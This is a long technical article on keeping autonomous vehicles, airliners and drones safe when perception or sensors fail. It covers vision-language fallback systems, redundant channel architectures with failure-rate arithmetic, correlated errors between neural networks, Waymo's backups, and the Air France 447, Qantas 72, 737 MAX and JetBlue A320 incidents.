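FORTRESS, the system presented in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025), does its slow reasoning before an alarm. It uses a vision-language model during normal flight to find possible landing sites and another model to list likely hazards, such as heat or nearby people. These queries take about 4 to 16 seconds each. After an alarm, the drone needs 0.011 seconds to check a location against the hazards and 1.28 seconds to plan a path. A car at 100 km/h would travel 36 meters in that time. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, notes that a robot needs a safe way to wait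 if the delay exceeds its safety margin.

How well FORTRESS distinguished safe from unsafe scenes depended on which text-comparison model it used. One model had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe scenes and on unsafe ones) of 97% on written boat scenarios but 73% on data from a walking robot. Another scored 90% on the robot data but 72% on the boat scenarios. A developer would have to know in advance which one to use. The vision model also proposed some landing sites near people or cars, which the later safety check has to reject.

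Ships have more time to respond. In *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025), vision-language models chose among short maneuvers that software had already checked would stay on open water. At least 11 people rated the options in each of 40 harbor scenes containing a fire, a diver's flag, a person in the water or a warning sign. The best model picked an acceptable maneuver in 68% of scenes, compared with 45% for always staying put and 50% for always keeping to starboard. With only 40 scenes, the margins of error overlap.

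The model took about 16 seconds to respond. Christensen and colleagues cite an experiment on highly automated inland vessels in which people could need more than 20 seconds to take control, so the maneuver may be useful for only a few seconds before a person takes over. In five trials on the water with a slower model, the delay was about 30 seconds, and the researchers raised the alarm by hand. The models often missed diver's flags, which are small but mean people may be under the boat.

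In other designs, the model proposes an action and conventional software checks it. *Safe Multi-Robot Coordination via VLM-LLM Reasoning and Reachability Analysis* (2026) allows 750 milliseconds for interpreting an image, 300 for reasoning and 100 for the safety check, and the robots hold their position if a check fails. *AutoAgent0* (2026) checks a car's recovery path before the car follows it. In the hardest situations, when no path passes, the car brakes without the same assurance.

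### Do the assumptions hold in practice?

All guarantees based on calibration depend on recorded failures that resemble the real ones. If D is 0.3, an alarm with a promised miss rate of 10% may miss 40% of faults, and nobody can calculate D for an unseen kind of failure. Fallback-Safe MPC is therefore well suited to known changes, such as taking an aircraft trained on American runways to Europe, but much less suited to unforeseen ones.

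In *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024), adding a failure detector and a fallback controller to a simulated taxiing aircraft reduced the share of states that led to failure from 25.75% to 14.83%. But the detector predicted failures poorly on a runway with yellow lines, because its training data included no such runway.

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) tested a method that corrects a car's perception while it drives. With perfect perception, the car completed all 54 simulated scenarios safely, but with learned perception it failed in 45. With the correction, it completed 33 of those 45 safely. In the other 12, the perception errors fell outside the range estimated from data. The safety proof assumes that errors stay within that range, so it did not apply to those scenarios.

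The remaining sensors also have to be reliable. In the taxiing experiment, the aircraft's speed reading was always correct. On a real snowy runway, a locked wheel can produce a speed reading of zero while the aircraft is still sliding. Snow also lengthens the stopping distance. In the worked example above, halving the deceleration to 0.5 m/s² doubles the possible sideways drift to 3 meters, which reduces how far the aircraft may be from the centerline from 3.2 meters to 1.7. The weather that blinds the camera can therefore also invalidate the fallback, unless the designers allowed for wrong speed readings and longer stopping distances.

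Finally, a recovery set has to exist and be reachable. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) measured this for simulated robot arms by returning to saved moments in failed attempts and trying different reactions. In one set of 66 failures, 14 contained a moment from which continuing had an estimated 50% or better chance of success. Adding a scripted recovery, in which the arm paused, released any object and pulled back, raised the number to 34. In the other 32, neither reaction met that threshold at any saved moment, so even a perfectly timed alarm would not have helped much. Under other test conditions, the scripted recovery made success less likely.

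Having more fallbacks to choose from can help. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) describes a safety filter that compares several fallback maneuvers while the robot moves, in case the designated one becomes unsuitable. Building a sufficiently varied set of maneuvers during operation is still unsolved.

Stopping in a motorway lane puts a car in a recovery set only if its designers can justify an assumption about how approaching drivers will react.

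## What if no safe state can be reached at once?

A system that switches off when it detects a fault is unsafe if the vehicle still needs it to reach a safe state. An airliner over the ocean may be three hours from the nearest runway and needs working flight controls until it lands. A car in fast traffic needs steering and brakes until it has stopped. If a fault occurs on a level crossing, the car has to clear the rails before it stops. In a long tunnel, it should usually drive out, because rescuers have trouble reaching a car stranded inside.

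Systems that cannot reach a safe state at once need a second way to do their job. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), the guideline volume of the ISO 26262 standard on faults in vehicle electronics, has a chapter on such systems.

### Four ways to keep working

| Design | What it survives | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Two self-checking channels | The loss of one channel, if that channel detects its own error | At least four processors for the work of one |
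| Two-out-of-three voting | One channel with any wrong output, even a plausible one | Three full channels and a very reliable voter |
| Dissimilar channels | Many design errors that would affect identical copies | Separate development and testing of each channel |
| Small backup that only stops the vehicle | The loss of the whole main system | Little hardware, but the trip ends |

*Reliability of fault-tolerant system architectures for automated driving systems* (2022) describes the first two. In a self-checking channel, two processors work on the same data and a third compares their results. If the results differ, the channel shuts down and a second channel, on a separate control unit, takes over. The comparison does not show which processor was wrong, but it doesn't have to, because the whole channel shuts down.

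In the voting design, three processors feed a fourth, which follows the majority. After one of the three fails, comparing the other two can still reveal a disagreement, but not which one is right. *A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving* (2020) cites the Boeing 777's flight controls as an example of triple redundancy and describes triple redundancy as too expensive for cars.

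Neither design helps if all the processors run the same faulty program, so designers use dissimilar hardware and software. But healthy dissimilar channels rarely produce identical results, so the comparison needs a tolerance. *Road vehicles* (2018), ISO's vocabulary for the standard, gives the example of two temperature sensors that trigger a fault reaction when they differ by 5 °C or more. If both sensors drift together, the check never triggers. ISO also warns that using dissimilar channels does not guarantee that they fail independently. For instance, water can flood a compartment that holds two control units, and a voltage surge can destroy two processors on the same power supply.

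The 2020 safety concept adds two cheaper channels to the main one. The first can maneuver the car with simpler algorithms and fewer sensors, and the second uses no sensors and only stops the car. Because the second channel has no inputs, an anomalous input cannot affect it, but it has all the drawbacks of the straight stop described earlier.

Some designs duplicate only the functions a vehicle cannot do without. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) examines a BMW design with two channels that can each drive the car. Its engine control may stop producing output after a fault, because a car without engine power can still steer and brake. *Experiences from Large-Scale Model Checking* (2020), on a BMW vehicle control system, explains that avoiding full duplication saves parts, but the system needs logic to switch between normal operation and three fallback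 channels. Engineers have to verify that logic too, since a mistake in it could disable a healthy channel.

Additional complete driving channels can also let a vehicle finish its trip. *The Safety Shell* (2023) compares several designs in seven tests of how they handle errors in the preferred driving channel. A design with one driving channel, a monitor and a fallback planner could not continue after the monitor predicted a collision. The Safety Shell, which selects among two or three parallel channels, kept driving without emergency braking in six tests. It also did so in the seventh at speeds below 10 m/s.

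### How long may a damaged system carry on?

After a fault, the vehicle has lost some or all of its backup. ISO uses the term "emergency operation" for the mode that keeps the vehicle safe after it reacts to a fault and until it reaches a safe state. The emergency operation time interval is how long the vehicle spends in this mode. The emergency operation tolerance time interval is the longest it can stay in this mode without unreasonable risk.

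For example, a car that loses one of its two steering motors might need 30 seconds to move onto the shoulder and stop. If its designers have justified a tolerance of three minutes, the car may do this, but it may not drive on for ten minutes to reach a garage.

The limit depends on how likely the remaining channel is to fail in the meantime. Suppose each of two channels fails on average once in 10,000 hours, so its failure rate λ is 10⁻⁴ per hour, and either channel can do the job alone. A first failure occurs at a rate of 2λ. The probability that the other channel fails during the time T needed to reach a safe state is about λ·T. The rate of losing both while still operating is therefore

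2λ · λT = 2λ²T

| Situation | T | Rate of losing both channels |
|---|---|---|
| Car stops on the shoulder | 30 seconds | 1.7×10⁻¹⁰ per hour |
| Car reaches the next exit | 3 minutes | 1×10⁻⁹ per hour |
| Car drives 10 km out of a tunnel at 80 km/h | 7.5 minutes | 2.5×10⁻⁹ per hour |
| Aircraft flies to a runway and lands | 3 hours | 6×10⁻⁸ per hour |

Aviation authorities aim for no more than about 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per flight hour. The failure rate of the car that stops in 30 seconds is a sixth of this target, while the aircraft's is 60 times the target. A third channel that could fly the aircraft on its own would reduce the aircraft's rate to about 3×10⁻¹¹.

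With two-out-of-three voting, the rate is 6λ²T, three times that of the pair, because the system has three channels that can fail and needs two of them to work. The pair has a lower rate only because the formula assumes that each channel detects all its own errors.

An undetected failure increases the risk of losing both channels much more. If a backup channel sits idle and the car tests it only every 100 hours, a failed backup goes unnoticed for 50 hours on average. The main channel then fails with no working backup at a rate of 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ × 50 = 5×10⁻⁷ per hour, 3,000 times the rate for the 30-second stop.

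The formula also assumes that the channels fail independently. If 1% of failures hit both channels at once, the system loses both at a rate of 0.01 × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁶ per hour, however quickly it can stop. For the car that stops in 30 seconds, that is 6,000 times the rate from separate failures, and for the aircraft it is 17 times. To meet the aviation target with these channels, no more than one failure in 100,000 could affect both.

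In a fleet of 4,000 cars that each drive 10 hours a day, separate failures alone would disable both channels in one of the cars about once in 400 years. With the shared failures included, this would happen about every 25 days.

### When both channels meet the same fog

A time limit works for a broken steering motor, because the second motor is unlikely to break in the next 30 seconds, but not for fog, because the second camera is in the same fog as the first. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) also places the two cases under different standards, assigning hardware, calibration and software faults to ISO 26262 and environmental interference to ISO 21448. A car could therefore stay within its emergency operation limit while every channel misreads the road.

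Different neural networks also make many of the same mistakes. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, trained pairs of networks to recognize handwritten letters and small photographs. They measured the correlation between the networks' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. The correlation was 0.71 to 0.74 for networks with the same training images and 0.57 to 0.66 for networks with no training images in common. Changing the network's architecture made almost no difference.

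If each network errs with a small probability p, both err on the same image with a probability of about

ρ·p + p²

If two networks are each wrong on 1% of images and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 0.01% of images. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, both will be wrong on about 0.6%, so the second network will be right on only about 40% of the images that the first gets wrong.

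Voting helped little for the same reason. Five networks that were each right on about 91% of letters reached 92% by majority vote, where independent errors would have given over 99%. Voting helped more in another test, where each of five networks was given an image of a three-dimensional digit from a different angle, which lowered the correlation to about 0.25. The networks were right 75% of the time on average, and the majority was right 82% of the time, where independent errors would have given 90%.

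The correlation was strongest where the networks were most certain, and was at least 0.96 on the half of the letter images with the least combined uncertainty. The networks probably made few errors on those images, and some of these may have come from mislabeling. But if two confident networks give the same wrong answer, comparing them won't expose the error.

Gottschalk and colleagues caution that their findings do not directly apply to cameras, lidar and radar. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector on the same scenes recorded on real roads, and checked which of 187,544 labeled objects each one found. The fourth column below multiplies the two miss rates to give the share of objects both detectors would be expected to miss if their misses were independent.

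| Distance | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% |
| 10 to 30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 13.2% | 19.7% |
| 30 to 50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 26.6% | 35.2% |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 47.9% | 58.3% |
| All objects | 53.6% | 39.8% | 21.3% | 31.2% |

These rates are much higher than a car's chance of overlooking an object until it hits it, because they treat each moment separately, while a car gets many chances to detect an object as it approaches. They also count a detection that is too far out of place as a miss. The excess over the figure for independent failures is more useful. Distance explains part of this excess, since faraway objects are hard for both sensors to detect, but an excess remains within each distance band. Even within 10 meters, the camera missed a third of the objects that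 the lidar missed. If a third of dangerous failures were shared, a second channel would make the car about three times safer, compared with 600,000 times in the calculation for a 30-second stop, which assumes independent failures.

Dissimilar sensors are still worth having. Within 10 meters, the lidar detected 72% of the objects that the camera missed, but beyond 50 meters it detected only 24%. The lidar is therefore most useful once a car has already slowed down, and helps less at 100 km/h, when the car needs 124 meters to stop.

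A second network on the same kind of sensor probably adds less than one on a different kind. In *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (2024), distance, apparent size and other factors affected how well three camera-based detectors found pedestrians, in nearly the same way for all three. The lidar-based detectors depended more on other factors and differed more from one another. In fog, radar is probably the best complement to a camera, because fog also scatters lidar's laser light. Possenti and colleagues describe radar as highly resilient to bad weather, although reflections can make it detect objects that are not there.

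Whether a car can keep driving safely after a sensor fails also depends on how it combines sensor data. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) argues that merging camera, radar and lidar data into one model of the surroundings provides overlapping views but not independent ones, because the model relies on all three sensors. If radar and lidar can support safe driving without the camera, the car can still rely on them when mud covers the lens. As Possenti and colleagues note, merging can also hide a failing sensor without identifying it. The car may then keep driving without detecting that it has lost a backup.

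The designer then has to decide what to do when the channels disagree. Suppose each channel misses 1% of pedestrians and raises a false alarm in 1% of empty scenes. If the car brakes when either of two channels reports a pedestrian, misses fall to 0.01% but false alarms rise to about 2%. If it brakes only when both do, misses rise to about 2% and false alarms fall to 0.01%. Two-out-of-three voting would reduce both error rates to about 0.03%. All these figures assume that the channels' errors are independent.

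Redundancy can make a car safer without making its safety much easier to prove, because the developer must also show that the redundant channels fail independently. If two channels are independent, a developer can show a failure probability of one in a billion for the system by showing about one in 32,000 for each channel, which takes far less test data. But Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that showing the errors are sufficiently uncorrelated takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly.

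### The backups in Waymo's cars

Waymo's sixth-generation robotaxi combines several of these designs. Its onboard computer, which Waymo introduced in *A look under our trunk* (2026), has two computing systems that, according to Fox News, can run the full driving workload in parallel, and if one develops a fault the other can take over. Running both in parallel should also reveal a failed backup sooner than leaving it idle would.

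Waymo's safety documentation describes a secondary computer that can bring the car to a safe stop if the primary system fails. The car also has backup brakes, a second steering system with its own controller and power supply, and independent power sources for critical systems. These backups cover the functions a car needs until it has stopped.

The car has 13 cameras, four lidars and several radars, according to TechRepublic's *Alphabet’s Waymo Unveils Custom Silicon to Power Its Next-Gen Robotaxis*. Waymo (2026) says that the cameras have built-in cleaning systems, and that lidar and radar provide redundancy when a camera's view is limited. The first lesson in Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) is that several kinds of sensor are indispensable. The measurements by Cao and colleagues support this, at least at short range.

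Some failures could still have a common cause. A custom chip processes the camera, lidar and radar data before the rest of the driving system receives it, so an error in the chip's design could affect the data from all three kinds of sensor at once. Shared software is a more familiar risk. In its report to NHTSA for the May 2026 recall over flooded lanes, Waymo estimated that all 3,791 driving systems concerned had the defect. If both computers in a car run the same defective software, both will plan to drive into the same flooded lane, and comparing their outputs will not reveal the error.

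## What does an airliner do when its air data disagrees?

An airliner cannot stop in flight, so it carries several copies of the sensors it depends on. Some of them measure air data, which include airspeed, altitude and angle of attack. Airspeed determines how much lift the wings can produce. Altitude is calculated from the pressure of the surrounding air. The angle of attack is the angle at which the air meets the wings. If it grows too large, the wings stall, meaning they lose much of their lift.

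An Airbus A330 measures its speed with three Pitot probes, which are small heated tubes facing forward. A probe measures the total pressure p_t of the air that rams into it, while other sensors measure the static pressure p_s of the air outside. At low speeds, with air density ρ, the speed is

v = √(2(p_t − p_s)/ρ)

At cruising speed the computers also correct for the compression of the air. If ice crystals block the pitot tube, the measured total pressure p_t falls toward the static pressure p_s and the calculated speed drops sharply, although the aircraft hasn't slowed down. The *Final Report* (2012) on the loss of Air France flight 447, by France's air accident investigation agency, the BEA, gives an example of one blocked probe corrupting other values too.

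| Quantity | Real value | Value calculated with a blocked probe |
|---|---|---|
| Speed relative to the speed of sound (Mach number) | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Indicated airspeed | 272 knots (504 km/h) | 97 knots |
| Altitude | 35,000 feet (10,700 m) | about 34,700 feet |
| Outside temperature | −54 °C | −31 °C |
| Wind | 30-knot headwind | 249-knot tailwind |

No real wind changes by 279 knots in a few seconds, so the aircraft has enough information to detect that its airspeed reading is wrong. The blockages that cause such errors usually clear by themselves within a minute or two.

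### How the computers compare three sources

The A330's flight control computers normally use the middle of three airspeed readings. If the readings are 272, 270 and 97 knots, the computers use 270. They then reject the 97-knot reading because it is too far from the others, and use the average of the remaining two. If those two later disagree by too much, the computers reject both.

This scheme fails if two probes ice up together. With readings of 272, 97 and 95 knots, the middle value is 97, and the correct reading, 272, is the outlier. The computers therefore have a second check, which triggers if the middle value falls by more than 30 knots in one second, faster than any airliner slows down in cruise.

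The autopilot runs on separate computers that need at least two valid sources of air data. If they have fewer, the autopilot disconnects with a loud warning, and so does the autothrust, which controls engine power.

### What the pilot loses at each step

The A330 is a fly-by-wire aircraft, in which computers turn the pilot's sidestick movements into movements of the control surfaces. A flight control law is the set of rules the computers use to do this.

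| Law | Effect of moving the stick | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Commands a load factor (how hard the aircraft pulls up or pushes down) and a rate of roll | Limits on pitch, bank, load factor, speed and angle of attack |
| Alternate | Still commands a load factor; in one version, roll inputs move the surfaces directly | Load factor limit remains, others weaken or disappear; a stall warning replaces the angle-of-attack limit |
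| Direct | Moves the control surfaces directly | None, apart from warnings |

In normal law, the aircraft will not stall even if the pilot holds the stick fully back, but in alternate law it can stall even if nobody touches the stick. If thrust is too low, the computers keep raising the nose to hold the commanded load factor while the speed falls. On a conventional aircraft, the pilot would have to pull harder and harder to do this, and would feel that something was wrong.

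Boeing's fly-by-wire 777 and 787 also have three modes: normal, secondary and direct. Their normal mode resists a dangerous input instead of blocking it, so a pilot who pulls hard enough can override the protection. The two pilots' control columns move together, whereas one A330 pilot cannot easily see what the other is doing with the sidestick.

### Air France 447

On June 1, 2009, an Air France A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet with 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two copilots in the cockpit. At 2:10:05 UTC the autopilot disconnected, after ice crystals had probably blocked the Pitot probes.

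| Seconds after disconnection | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | The control law changed to alternate. The copilot in the right seat took control and pulled the nose up |
| 11 | The other copilot said "we've lost the speeds" |
| 31 | The left speed display became correct again, at 223 knots. The aircraft was above 37,000 feet and climbing |
| 46 | The stall warning began to sound continuously. The copilot selected full thrust and kept pulling |
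| About 60 | All three displayed speeds agreed, at 185 knots. The aircraft soon peaked at about 38,000 feet |
| 97 | The captain returned. The aircraft was falling at 10,000 feet per minute, and the stall warning stopped |
| About 130 | The copilot lowered the nose, and the stall warning restarted |
| 263 | The aircraft hit the sea, killing everyone on board |

The computers worked as designed. Two airspeed readings had dropped sharply within about a second, so the autopilot disconnected and the rapid-fall check triggered alternate law. BEA simulated the next minute without the copilot's inputs and found that the aircraft would have rolled gradually to the left, with only small changes in pitch and altitude.

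The climb used up the speed. An aircraft that trades speed for height without extra thrust slows from v₁ to

v₂ = √(v₁² − 2gh)

where h is the height gained and g is 9.8 m/s². Climbing 3,000 feet (914 meters) from a true airspeed of 237 m/s leaves 196 m/s. The air is also thinner higher up, so the wings need a larger angle of attack to hold the aircraft up. In cruise at Mach 0.8, the margin before the stall warning is only about 1.5 degrees.

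At impact the aircraft was descending about as fast as it was moving forward, so its path sloped down at roughly 45 degrees. Its nose pointed 16 degrees above the horizon. Ignoring wind, the air therefore met the wings at about 60 degrees. The cockpit did not display this angle, called the angle of attack, and a pilot looking only at the nose position would have seen something like an ordinary climb.

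### A stall warning that stopped when the stall got worse

The ice also interfered with the stall warning, which sounds when the angle of attack exceeds a threshold that depends on Mach number. The falsely low Mach readings raised that threshold to about 10 degrees. As a result, the warning sounded only twice in the first 15 seconds, each time for less than a second, when it should have continued for several seconds.

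A different rule later silenced the stall warning. If all three measured airspeeds are below 60 knots, the computers treat the angle-of-attack readings as invalid, because the sensors need a minimum airflow to work. This prevents false warnings, but in the deep stall the measured speeds fell below 60 knots while the angle of attack exceeded 40 degrees, so the warning stopped after 54 seconds.

When the copilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the readings became valid and the warning came back. At least twice, the copilot responded by pulling the nose up again, and the warning stopped. BEA considers that by the time the captain returned it was doubtless too late to recover, so this logic probably didn't cause the loss of the aircraft, but it made the situation much harder for the captain to understand.

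### Why the crew did not recognize the stall

The copilot took control almost immediately, much faster than most drivers in the car experiments described earlier, but then handled the aircraft poorly. BEA attributes the first excessive inputs to startle, the shock of a sudden, unexpected event, which disrupts movement and thinking. It finds the continued nose-up inputs harder to explain.

The cockpit displays and alerts gave the crew little help. The flight control computers had detected a sudden drop in several airspeeds, but no message on the central display reported it. The messages listed consequences, such as the loss of autothrust, and one gave a maximum speed but no minimum. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning. The flight director, a pair of green bars that show the pilot which way to steer, vanished and reappeared several times. When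 the stall warning began, the bars were indicating a slight nose-up input.

Neither copilot had trained in flying manually or handling unreliable airspeed at high altitude. Their stall exercises were at low altitude, and they expected the warning and had already prepared their response.

BEA also studied thirteen earlier cases of unreliable airspeed in cruise on A330s and similar A340s. Those crews generally held their pitch or descended, and the flights continued safely. Crews in such cases never seem to have used the emergency maneuver for unreliable airspeed and tended to consider stall warnings irrelevant. The early disconnection had worked before, but mainly because the pilots did very little while the ice cleared. Manufacturers and regulators had taken the good outcomes as a sign that the procedure worked.

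Air France already knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace its probes with a newer model. It modified its first aircraft on May 30, two days before the accident.

### Qantas 72

Eight months earlier, another A330 had reacted too strongly to bad data. *In-flight upset* (2011), by Australia's transport accident investigator, the ATSB, describes a Qantas flight from Singapore to Perth on October 7, 2008. At 37,000 feet, one of the aircraft's three air data units began sending other systems brief false values, or spikes, including false angles of attack marked as valid. The autopilot soon disconnected. Two minutes after the first spikes, the flight control computers pushed the nose down.

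The computers compared all three angle-of-attack values. If the values agreed, the computers used the average of those from units 1 and 2. If the value from either of these units deviated significantly, they used a stored value for 1.2 seconds and then returned to current data.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the true angle is 2 degrees and unit 1 briefly reports 50. The filter detects the spike and holds the stored value of 2 degrees, which protects the aircraft from a single spike of any size. But if another spike is present when the 1.2 seconds run out, the computers average 50 and 2 to get 26 degrees and react as if the aircraft were about to stall.

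The middle value of the three readings would still have been 2 degrees. Averaging helps offset the effect of sideways airflow, which affects sensors on opposite sides of the nose in opposite directions, but it also lets every sensor, including a faulty one, influence the result.

The command lasted less than two seconds. The aircraft pitched to 8.4 degrees nose-down and lost 650 feet, and almost everyone who was not strapped in hit the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 of them seriously. A second, milder pitch-down followed less than three minutes later. The pilots then diverted and landed safely.

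Even with the autopilot disconnected, the automated protections of normal law were still active and acted on data that the pilots could not check in time.

The ATSB found no other case in 28 million flight hours on A330s and A340s. One event in that time is a rate of about 4×10⁻⁸ per hour, which certification rules permit for an event of this severity. Peer reviews, simulations and a safety assessment in the early 1990s did not reveal the gap in the filter, because nobody had fully considered that a unit might produce frequent spikes. Airbus has since redesigned the algorithm.

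### The Boeing 737 MAX

On the 737 MAX, false readings from a single angle-of-attack sensor could cause software called MCAS to push the nose down. Boeing had added MCAS, which moved the horizontal stabilizer on the tail when the angle of attack became too high. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight. It worked only in manual flight with the flaps retracted, so flying by hand gave no protection against it.

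On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. One of its two angle-of-attack sensors read about 21 degrees too high, which led the flight-control software, MCAS, to push the nose down. Each time the pilots corrected the stabilizer and released the trim switch, MCAS could start again five seconds later. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing 157 people. Its left angle-of-attack sensor showed about 75 degrees while the right one showed about 15.

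Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognize the unwanted movement and switch off the electric stabilizer trim. A Lion Air crew did so the day before the first crash, on the aircraft that later crashed. But Boeing's simulator tests of pilots' reactions left out the other alerts that a false angle-of-attack reading sets off, such as a shaking control column and a warning of unreliable airspeed. Like the crew of Air France 447, the pilots had to identify the cause from many symptoms.

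In the revised software, MCAS switches off if the two sensors' readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees. This would have disabled it in both accidents. MCAS also activates only once per event, and the pilots can always counter it by pulling on the control column. The software does not need to identify which sensor is wrong, because the aircraft can fly without MCAS.

### Speed without Pitot probes

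An aircraft can estimate its speed from its own weight. In steady flight the wings must carry that weight, so a known angle of attack implies a certain speed:

v_e = √(2·n·W/(ρ₀·S·C_L))

Here W is the weight, n the load factor, S the wing area and C_L the lift coefficient, which engineers know for each angle of attack. Using the sea-level air density ρ₀ gives a speed close to what the pilot's display normally shows. For an A330 weighing 205 tonnes, with a wing area of 362 m² and an assumed C_L of 0.5, the speed is about 135 m/s, or 262 knots. An error of 10% in C_L changes it by only about 5%.

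Airbus and Boeing both offer backup displays that estimate airspeed using angle-of-attack sensors instead of Pitot probes. On the Airbus A350, the computers can also switch to backup data automatically and keep the autopilot available in some cases where older aircraft would disconnect it. The backup estimate can still be wrong if the angle-of-attack readings are false, as they were on Qantas Flight 72 and in the 737 MAX crashes.

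Other remedies concern the crew. In summer 2009, Air France introduced simulator sessions on unreliable airspeed, alternate law at high altitude and the approach to a stall. Since 2019, US rules have required airlines to train pilots in full stalls and recovery from unusual attitudes. BEA recommended that training include surprises, which is difficult because pilots often know the scenarios in advance. It also asked regulators to consider a dedicated message for such sensor faults, an angle-of-attack display, and changes to the 60-knot rule and the flight director.

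After the accident, test pilots from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) flew multiple Pitot blockages in a simulator and confirmed the earlier severity rating of "major", two levels below "catastrophic". The test pilots knew what to expect, so this is weak evidence of how a startled airline crew would respond.

### The A320 directive of November 2025

On October 30, 2025, a JetBlue A320 cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air suddenly pitched down. The aircraft lost about 100 feet of altitude and there were 22 minor injuries, according to NTSB Reports (2025), an independent website that republishes US accident records. The autopilot stayed engaged and corrected the movement after 4 to 5 seconds, according to BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*.

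The suspected cause was one of the two elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which help move the control surfaces. JetBlue's report, quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries* (2025), identified ELAC 2 as the cause. On November 28, Airbus told airlines in its *Alert Operators Transmission* (2025) that one type of ELAC, running software version L104, was vulnerable to solar flares. In the worst case, the elevator could move hard enough to overload the aircraft's structure.

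EASA required airlines to replace or modify the affected computers before the next passenger flight. For most aircraft this meant going back to the previous software, L103+. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimates that about 550 of the 2,007 US-registered aircraft it covers might need the change, at three hours of work each. According to AeroMorning, Airbus had developed L104 to reduce the risk of losing control in flight.

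The cause of the JetBlue event is still unsettled. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive* (2026), which replaced the first directive in July, still calls the computer's malfunction only a "possible contributing factor" and does not mention solar flares. NTSB Reports says the US investigation is ongoing and mentions a concern about the software's design. BEA's early notice suggests that the pitch-down probably happened while control was switching from one ELAC to the other. According to AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent*, lawyers for three passengers suing JetBlue, Airbus and the computer's maker, Thales, emphasize this point.

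The two explanations are compatible, because radiation could have corrupted data in one computer and the handover to a backup could then have disturbed the elevator. The ATSB also considered radiation in the Qantas case, but could neither confirm nor rule out a particle strike on the air data unit.

### Disconnect early or keep flying?

The argument for disconnecting the autopilot early is that it should not act on unreliable data. BEA warns that an autopilot engaged when two airspeeds are similar but false could command movements unsuited to the aircraft's real speed. In December 2010, EASA told crews to wait until the airspeeds had been plausible for 30 seconds before reconnecting the autopilot. Pilots can also use evidence that the computers do not, such as the sound of ice crystals on the windshield.

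When the automation disconnects early, the crew loses several layers of help at once. On Air France 447, the pilots lost the autopilot, the autothrust and the stall protection within a few seconds, and had to fly by hand while diagnosing the fault. BEA points out that the safety case assumed a crew would first control the flight path and then identify the problem. Once the crew failed to control the flight path, identifying the problem became almost impossible, so the two defenses were not independent.

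Restoring the protections as soon as the data recovered would also have been difficult. Two of the three airspeed sources agreed again at least five seconds before the continuous stall warning, but alternate law stayed active for the rest of the flight. The aircraft would have stalled before a 30-second check for restoring normal law was complete, but restoring it without a check might have meant relying on two frozen probes.

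Simpler automation seems to be the better response to a loss of airspeed data in cruise. The inertial sensors still measured pitch and bank, and the engines worked normally. An autopilot that held the wings level, kept the pitch at its previous 2.5 degrees and left the thrust unchanged would not have needed airspeed data for the minute or so that the ice lasted. The successful crews did nearly the same by hand. In the runtime assurance terms used earlier, steady cruise is a recovery set for a short time, but a steep climb after takeoff or flight in a severe storm is not.

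The 737 MAX shows the limits of this approach. Automation that keeps working after a sensor fault needs independent evidence for its actions, and its authority must be limited enough that it can't crash the aircraft if that evidence is wrong. It also has to alert the pilots to which measurement it has stopped using, because they may have to take over later with less time and altitude.

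## What does an uncrewed aircraft do when something goes wrong?

An uncrewed aircraft has nobody on board, so its designers can sacrifice it to protect people on the ground and in other aircraft. For example, it can come down under a parachute or switch off its motors in flight, which an airliner cannot do. But it also has no crew to fly by hand when the automation fails. Its pilot relies on a radio connection, and engineers call losing that connection "lost link".

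### Contingency and emergency procedures

European operators assess many of the riskier drone flights with the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) contains the current version, 2.5. SORA's target is fewer than one death per million flight hours among uninvolved people on the ground.

SORA separates abnormal situations from loss of control. In an abnormal situation, such as when a component fails but its backup works, the flight cannot continue under standard procedures, but nobody is in immediate danger. The crew then uses a contingency procedure, which either restores normal flight or ends the flight safely, such as by returning home. Control is lost when no contingency procedure can deal with the problem, or when the outcome "highly relies on providence". Emergency procedures are then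 meant to regain control or limit the harm until the flight has ended.

Both kinds of procedure need space. The drone normally stays inside a volume called the flight geography. The contingency volume surrounds the flight geography, and a drone that enters it has to turn back or land. The ground risk buffer surrounds the footprint of the contingency volume, and a drone that has flown out of control should come down in this buffer.

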